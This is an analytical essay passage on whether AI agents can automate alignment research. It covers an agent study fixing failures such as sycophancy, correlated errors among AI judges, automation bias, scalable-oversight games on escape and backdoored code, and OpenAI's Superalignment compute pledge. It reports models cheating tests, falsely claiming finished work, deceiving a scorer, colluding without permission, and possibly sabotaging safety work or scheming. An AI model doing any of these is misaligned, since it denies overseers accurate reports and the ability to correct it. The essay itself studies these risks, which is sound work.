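| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The altered test would count as reward hacking, and the misleading note to the engineer as deception.

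For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The five agents each then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The result went onto a leaderboard and forum that all five could read before their next attempt.

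The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 85% on a benchmark has closed 45 of the 60 points between it and a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares closed. Because this multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The team also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

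According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in audits with Petri, and they carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents' results didn't generalise when they worked on a single benchmark, so the people who picked several different benchmarks for each failure had already done some of the interpreting.

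The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a known technique. The agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with the literature review and 20.7% without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

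Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted designs without getting to improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score each time. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might well have fixed some of those. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

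The deception result shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human idea closed around two-thirds of the gap without being tested or revised.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher to spend eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents didn't seem to need people for the starting idea, since they did about as well in 30 runs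 where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began from a human proposal.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is striking, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only those ten failures. It also barely tests whether a weak model can align a strong one, because the two models are about equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

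Anthropic's blog has an earlier version of the study under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is a fairer description of the failures. It means that people have already noticed a failure, agreed on what it is and built several ways to measure it, and the 48 hours start only after that. If the altered test were a new kind of cheating, the agents would have no measure to optimise.

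### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without a score to optimize. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to produce a publishable paper. The original authors then graded the result as conference reviewers.

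The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

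The agents' problems began when they tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got weak results and concluded that the ideas were wrong. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of ways to detect unfamiliar data, and when these failed, it concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

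AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used its whole budget in just over two days and found a better dataset, but made most of the same mistakes.

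Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, both papers broke the conference's page limit and drew conclusions their evidence couldn't support, so blind reviewers would probably have rejected them too. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may soon be outdated, but it makes the Anthropic study easier to interpret. Opus 4.8 could beat experienced researchers' first ideas when it received a score every half hour showing its progress, but it did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

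### How much faster capabilities research has become

Developers use the same agents to make AI more capable, and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index now measures how much of that work the agents do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

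The company worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Outsiders may soon be able to check the result. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

Even an accurate index wouldn't measure speed. If AI made the 26% of work that it leads instantaneous and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times. For research as a whole to go twice as fast, with a tenth of the work unchanged, the other 90% would have to go 2.25 times faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but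 that it didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. One reason is that people still check the work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

Staff estimate much larger gains. In a March poll, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview gave them about four times their usual output, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself. Output can grow faster than progress, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed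 up research before automating it fully. In November, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic.

Models' judgement may be improving as well. In the same summary, gentic.news reports that the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the researcher did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than abandoning a line of work, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed.

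These figures count safety research together with everything else, so they don't show whether it is speeding up as much. There are reasons to think it could. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than people to work on them, so they could use extra labour. Alignment experiments also tend to need less computing power than capabilities experiments. In one week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI was driving, which suggests that safety work is at least no harder to hand to agents than other AI research and development.

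Chen and colleagues expect alignment to fall behind capability anyway. Their agents learned quickly because each experiment took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and if a single test took three days, a researcher would get one result in the time that now yields 144. More chips would allow more tests at once, but each round of learning would still have to wait for the results of the previous one. They worry that alignment would keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

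### Research that people can check only by thinking

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. What he calls normal science has no single number to raise, but researchers can keep correcting it with experiments or check it as they would a mathematical proof. Conceptual research can't be checked in either way when people need to judge it, so they have to rely on thinking and argument. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreement has lasted much longer than in physics.

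Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Chen and colleagues turned the ten failures into numerical measures. Studying why a model hides its reasoning is mostly normal science. Judging whether reassuring experiments make a good case that a much stronger model will be safe is largely conceptual, because nobody can run the decisive experiment before its release.

Carlsmith's main worry here is evaluation failure, in which AI could do good research but people can't judge research well enough to elicit it. Training then rewards the wrong thing, and the AI may learn to flatter the evaluator's assumptions or cheat the check. In other cases, people may read a theory and not know what to make of it. Developers face the same problem in capabilities research, so they have a commercial reason to solve it. But while they can retry a training run that a bad idea ruins, they may not get a second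 chance if they release a dangerous model because the case for releasing it was flawed.

The NeurIPS experiment isn't an evaluation failure in this sense, because the experts easily recognised the bad work and the AI reviewers rejected it as well. The experiment lacked an agent that could do better. Developers might be able to train one on that kind of criticism, though Kirgis and colleagues caution that because both papers were poor, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

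Errors in conceptual research may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it and a solution exists. The work might look compelling but contain critical errors that both humans and agents miss, leaving a developer confident that it had aligned a model when it hadn't. Small chances of error also add up. If a safety case depends on 20 findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. If the same agents produced all 20, the agents could share a blind spot, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

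Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check, then using it to improve the checking. An automated researcher could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them alone can find them with AI help. It could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. People can also judge the source of the research instead of the research itself, much as readers who can't follow a textbook's equations rely on its authors' reputation and on peer review. Developers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems nobody can grade.

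Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce an "alignment MVP", AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual breakthroughs. He expects that getting from there to superintelligence will take a good deal of conceptual work. The plan seems sensible, but its first step is harder than it may sound. The agents couldn't yet answer the two NeurIPS questions, which were experimental ones of the sort he hopes to automate early.

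### Whether there is a safety feedback loop at all

Some critics accept that AI will help with safety but deny that safety gains compound as capability gains do. They argue that a more capable model is directly useful for building the next one, while a safer model isn't automatically better at making its successor safe. On this view, every advance speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, the gap keeps widening, and only a halt would let safety catch up.

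Defenders reply that safety work doesn't have to grow as fast as capabilities work if there is enough of it. Suppose a company has AI labour equal to 3 million top researchers and puts 20% of it on alignment. In two months it gets 100,000 researcher-years, as much as 10,000 people would do in ten years. Even at 12%, the share in Anthropic's July sample, it would take a little over three months. That much work would help enormously unless takeoff were very fast, or alignment were very hard or needed a great deal of computing power.

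The critics' best answer is that this assumes the alignment problem, or at least a large piece of it, is already solved, because those 3 million researchers have to be capable of conceptual work and honest about it. The defenders think that piece is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, since people could test systems at roughly human level many times and learn from their failures. The critics doubt that methods which work on today's models will carry over even to systems at that level.

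Of the work discussed here, the experiment with Sonnet 5 bears most directly on this dispute, because it had one model improve the alignment of a slightly stronger one. For this to become a loop, the repaired Opus 4.8 would have to be better at aligning its own successor than Sonnet 5 would have been, including on failures that no benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues stopped after the first round, so they did not test this.

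## When the tools themselves cannot be relied on

The safety loop can continue only if people can trust a repaired model's findings about its successor. Those findings could mislead them in four ways. The model may be wrong, or a second model that checks it may be wrong in the same places. The person reading the result may accept it without looking closely. Or the model may be deceiving everyone. These failures need different remedies. For example, running a task ten times exposes random errors, but a deceptive model can give the same bad answer each time.

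### Ordinary errors

Most bad output doesn't require a hidden motive. If training rewards work that looks finished, a model given a task it can't do may produce something that only looks finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites the developers' own documents, which report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues don't count isolated episodes like these as scheming, a term they reserve for agents that covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.

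People still catch many of these errors fairly easily. That may change, because training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which a reviewer would spot 80. Training on her ratings removes nine-tenths of the errors she would spot and none of the others. The reports are much better, with 28 errors left, but she catches only 8 of those and so overestimates how much the model has improved.

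Some errors are also hard to spot because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checks the statistics might never look at the file name.

In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether" until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. People find out that a forecast was wrong when its deadline passes, and that a software patch was faulty when someone attacks it. Ordinary error is therefore manageable in much of the work that responders would give to AI. It is much less manageable in judging whether a powerful model is safe to release, because the release itself may reveal the mistake.

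### Errors that two models share

The obvious remedy for an unreliable model is to have a second model check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things.

If two checkers each miss one in ten of a program's flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of flaws that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Flaws that both miss | Extra flaws the second checker finds |
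|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second checker finds 18 of the 100 flaws that the first missed. A much cruder checker that missed 30% of flaws, independently of the first, would find 70 of them. Two such crude checkers, independent of each other, would together miss 90 of all 1,000 flaws, nearly matching the two better checkers, which miss 82.

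Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models have this problem. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how much its answers overlapped with each judge's, beyond the overlap expected by chance between two independent models with the same accuracies.

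Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because good models earn high scores and also tend to agree with good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

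A second finding, which matters more for a continuous takeoff, is that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. If the trend continues, a regulator who uses a rival company's model for a second opinion will get a less independent opinion each year. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and it can't show what causes the overlap. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that panels of models will automatically judge better as the models improve.

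The remedy is to choose checkers partly for their differences, and to measure those differences before relying on the checkers. Differences between models may also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

Separate findings can share errors too. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers that conclude a model is not scheming may all assume the same theory of how models behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed mapping such dependencies with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. This helps only with dependencies people already know about.

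### Readers who stop checking

People who use a tool that is usually right learn that checking it rarely turns up an error. This leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

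The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice did not affect scores on the three clean cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

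I'd be careful with the size of that effect, though.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice.

Earlier evidence is more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or the same people unaided. An unreliable tool can therefore still help as long as its users keep thinking, but that becomes harder as the volume of work grows, as it did for the overloaded reviewers at the software company.

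Remedies are meant to focus scrutiny where the errors are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians, designed around "trust calibration", which means matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest making agents point out the important decisions in their work to reviewers. An institution could also plant known errors, as the Pakistani trial did, and count how many its staff catch. Carlsmith raises a slower danger that such drills wouldn't remove. Even when AI does what people intend, people who hand work over to it may understand less and less of what they are supposed to control.

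### Sabotage

Carlsmith's "differential sabotage" is the possibility that a power-seeking AI would do good work on making AI more capable but bad work on making it safe, because successful safety work would get in its way. The AI might also get away with this, since sabotaging a training run lowers a score that somebody is watching, while a subtly misleading safety evaluation may not lower any score. Weak evaluation therefore makes sabotage easier, though it can also give wrong results without any sabotage.

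Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI would also have reasons to do bad work on biodefence and public reasoning. The warning matters most for governments, because it makes their forecasts, threat assessments and treaty advice suspect too.

Spot checks work much better against error than against sabotage. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 software patches, and inspectors who always recognise a bad patch examine 100 at random. If ten patches are bad by accident, the inspectors have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, which would prompt them to look further. If the AI has corrupted a single patch, on the system that matters most, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors can improve their odds by checking every high-stakes patch, but then the AI has a reason to do serious harm through a patch classed as low-stakes.

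The case for expecting this behaviour still rests mostly on argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face deceived an automated scorer and coordinated without permission, but they were mostly trying to get a better result on their test. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell whether it had a motive or made a mistake, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its chain-of-thought monitoring had weakened.

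Control techniques may still get useful work out of a misaligned early system. If those techniques fail, and AI helps only with AI research, Cotra hopes that transparency rules will make the failure widely known and prompt a slowdown. She calls that a bad world even with the slowdown, because people would have to do the protective work themselves.

### What checking costs

Control techniques, careful review and second opinions all take time, so Cotra sees a dilemma between checking everything and trusting the AI with too much.

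In the hypothetical 24-month response, detection, analysis and drafting took nine months, and AI that worked ten times faster cut them to 0.9 months. If people have to check the results, the checking adds back some fraction of the original nine months.

| Checking time, as a share of the original work | Real speed-up of the three steps | Length of the three steps | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
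| None | 10 times | 0.9 months | 15.9 months |
| 10% | 5 times | 1.8 months | 16.8 months |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 3.6 months | 18.6 months |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 5.4 months | 20.4 months |
| 90% | none | 9 months | 24 months |

Faster AI barely helps once checking takes most of the time. If checking takes 30% of the original time, an AI that did the three steps instantly would still speed them up only 3.3 times.

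Optimists reply that checking is often much easier than producing. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof far faster than anyone can find one, and engineers can test a patch without knowing how to write it. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks of this kind, though they suspect that similarity between models may matter there too. Several people can also check separate parts of the work at once, which saves time but not labour. This argument is weaker for threat assessments. To find out whether an AI left out an important document, an analyst may have to read most of the documents, which pushes the checking share back towards 90%.

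Another reply is that people can check AI tools closely at first and check less as the tools build up a track record. If a tool makes no errors in 299 independent test cases, its users can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases like those is below 1%. Forecasting suits this approach because forecasts are scored regularly. But a record on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones, and developers replace their models every few months. Continuity helps, since a slightly better model will probably resemble its predecessor, but each new model should still get some fresh testing.

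A good track record is also poor evidence that a model isn't scheming, since a schemer could behave perfectly until the stakes were high enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith puts special weight on detecting and preventing scheming, because he plans to judge a model by its work on problems people can grade, and that plan depends on ruling out scheming.

### Older models as overseers

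The reply best suited to a continuous takeoff is to have models people already trust check the slightly stronger ones that come next. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and lists candidates that include having AIs debate each other and having models critique their own answers.

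Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 Elo points, which means the stronger player would win about ten out of eleven ordinary contests.

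| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. These results are for the best strategy Engels and colleagues found, and the options they considered included closing the gap in several smaller steps.

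They assume that the fitted lines continue, however, and the results of the games were less bleak. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. Smarter attackers wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped attackers. All the attackers were also prompted to play their part, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of a model with its own reasons to deceive.

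Smaller steps help, up to a point, when overseers have an advantage. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable attacker ten times in eleven, and the model that needs oversight is 800 Elo points above the one people trust. If ability helps both sides equally, the formula that Engels and colleagues use gives a single leap a 9% chance of success. Two steps of 400 points succeed 25% of the time, and four steps of 200 points succeed 33% of the time. Eight steps do worse, at 27%, because each extra step adds another chance of failure. When attackers have the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

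If the first trusted model in the chain is scheming, it can corrupt the evidence about every model after it. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine many uncertain, correlated findings into the overall safety judgement a developer needs before release.

Engels and colleagues also calculate how risk accumulates over time. If every new generation brings a 10% chance of an irreversible oversight failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations. That takes 28 months if a new generation arrives every four months, and 14 months if one arrives every two. To keep the risk over a given period from rising as development speeds up, each check would have to become more reliable even though people would have less time to carry it out.

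## Promises to devote AI compute and labour to safety

More reliable checks take more research, and a developer that gives chips and engineers to that research has fewer left for its next product. The resources premise holds only if companies make this trade-off on a large scale and stick to it when rivals don't. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI.

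### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Their plan, which they gave themselves four years to carry out, closely followed the optimistic argument. They would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to multiply its work, and then align stronger systems step by step.

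OpenAI makes the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It first mentions its new team and, in the same sentence, says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it adds "over the next four years" and directs the compute at the general problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expects many teams to contribute. The second wording leaves open how much of the 20% the Superalignment team itself would get. Lawfare noted that this was not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power.

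Less than eleven months later, OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is based on accounts from half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

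Office politics probably worsened the team's access to compute. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Five of them said access got worse after these events, while another said it had been bad from the start.

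Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

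Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each model. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the move but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training the models may have more influence on them, but may also find it harder to identify a budget of their own.

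A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026), gave the first figure for the shortfall. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

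In the quoted passages, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept its better hardware for work that made money, but does not deny the 1% to 2% figure. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" responded to a separate charge that the company had given up on alignment. He said its alignment team was one of the largest and most compute-rich research programmes there, and did the same sort of work as the Superalignment team had. Zvi accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment research but doubts that either team's methods would work on a superintelligence.

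Both investigations rely largely on unnamed insiders, some of whom may be sources for both, and no outsider seems to have seen the company's records of compute use. But Leike complained about the shortage under his own name, and Murati's reported answer is hard to reconcile with the company believing it was keeping its promise.

### Twenty per cent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

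These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units a year and that its total then tripled annually. The company would use 100 units in the first year and 2,700 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
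| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 0.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.6% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the reading in the first row, which is probably how most people understood the promise. On every other reading, OpenAI could have literally kept its promise while safety's share of its compute fell below 1% by 2027. On the last row's reading, even the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would have been consistent with the promise at the beginning. Because the second wording covered work by "many teams", OpenAI could also have counted compute that the Superalignment team never used.

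The refusals still look bad. A company gets most of the benefit of a promise that recruits researchers and reassures the public on the day it makes the announcement, but it has to supply the compute and labour every quarter afterwards. Vague terms let it put this off without ever announcing that it has changed its mind.

### Other numbers

Three days after Leike resigned, Science published a much larger demand in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper that had first circulated the previous October. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), including the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

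A share of the current budget is a better measure than a share of a past stock, because it grows as the company does. But the one-third includes work on robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, and methods for reflecting the values of different populations. A company could plausibly count some of the work it did to make its chatbot more dependable for paying customers. Bengio and colleagues also wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a model showed a given dangerous ability, and wanted independent experts to scrutinise them.

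EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an estimated 6% of its research compute for safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. This is a measurement rather than a commitment, so Anthropic could let the share fall without breaking a promise. The figure also leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, 6% of research would be 3% of the total.

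Cotra has observed that no laboratory has stated what share of its AI labour it would redirect to protective work in crunch time. OpenAI's 20% pledge still seems to be the only promise of its kind from a leading developer. Most later pledges that give a figure are of money. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that backs some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anyone can check whether a fixed sum reached an outside fund, but this sum is less than a hundredth of the New Yorker's valuation of the Superalignment compute, which was potentially more than a billion dollars.

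The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, promised far more. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation will give out $1 billion within a year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. Most of the named causes, such as health research and jobs, have little to do with alignment.

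ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post from November, asks for a promise with a trigger. Companies would commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. If five points correspond to one doubling of METR's task horizon, as they used to, 205 is about seven doublings away, or some 29 months at a four-month doubling time.

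The figure of 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs at the low end. I don't think the analogy is strong, because nobody knows how to build the equivalent of a containment dome for a superintelligence. ptd concedes that the demand is far too small for AI that close to beating the best human experts. Some plans to reallocate compute would hold capability research under 20%. ptd still defends 25% as something companies might agree to and a precedent for stricter rules.

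### Where the compute would come from

Suppose two rivals have equal compute, and each progresses in proportion to the amount it uses for capabilities. If one moves 20% of that compute to safety, it needs twelve months to make the progress the other makes in 9.6. A lead of two or three months would disappear within about a year, and executives who think the leader will shape the technology have a reason to think losing the lead would be bad for safety too. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe developers as having to risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take that risk.

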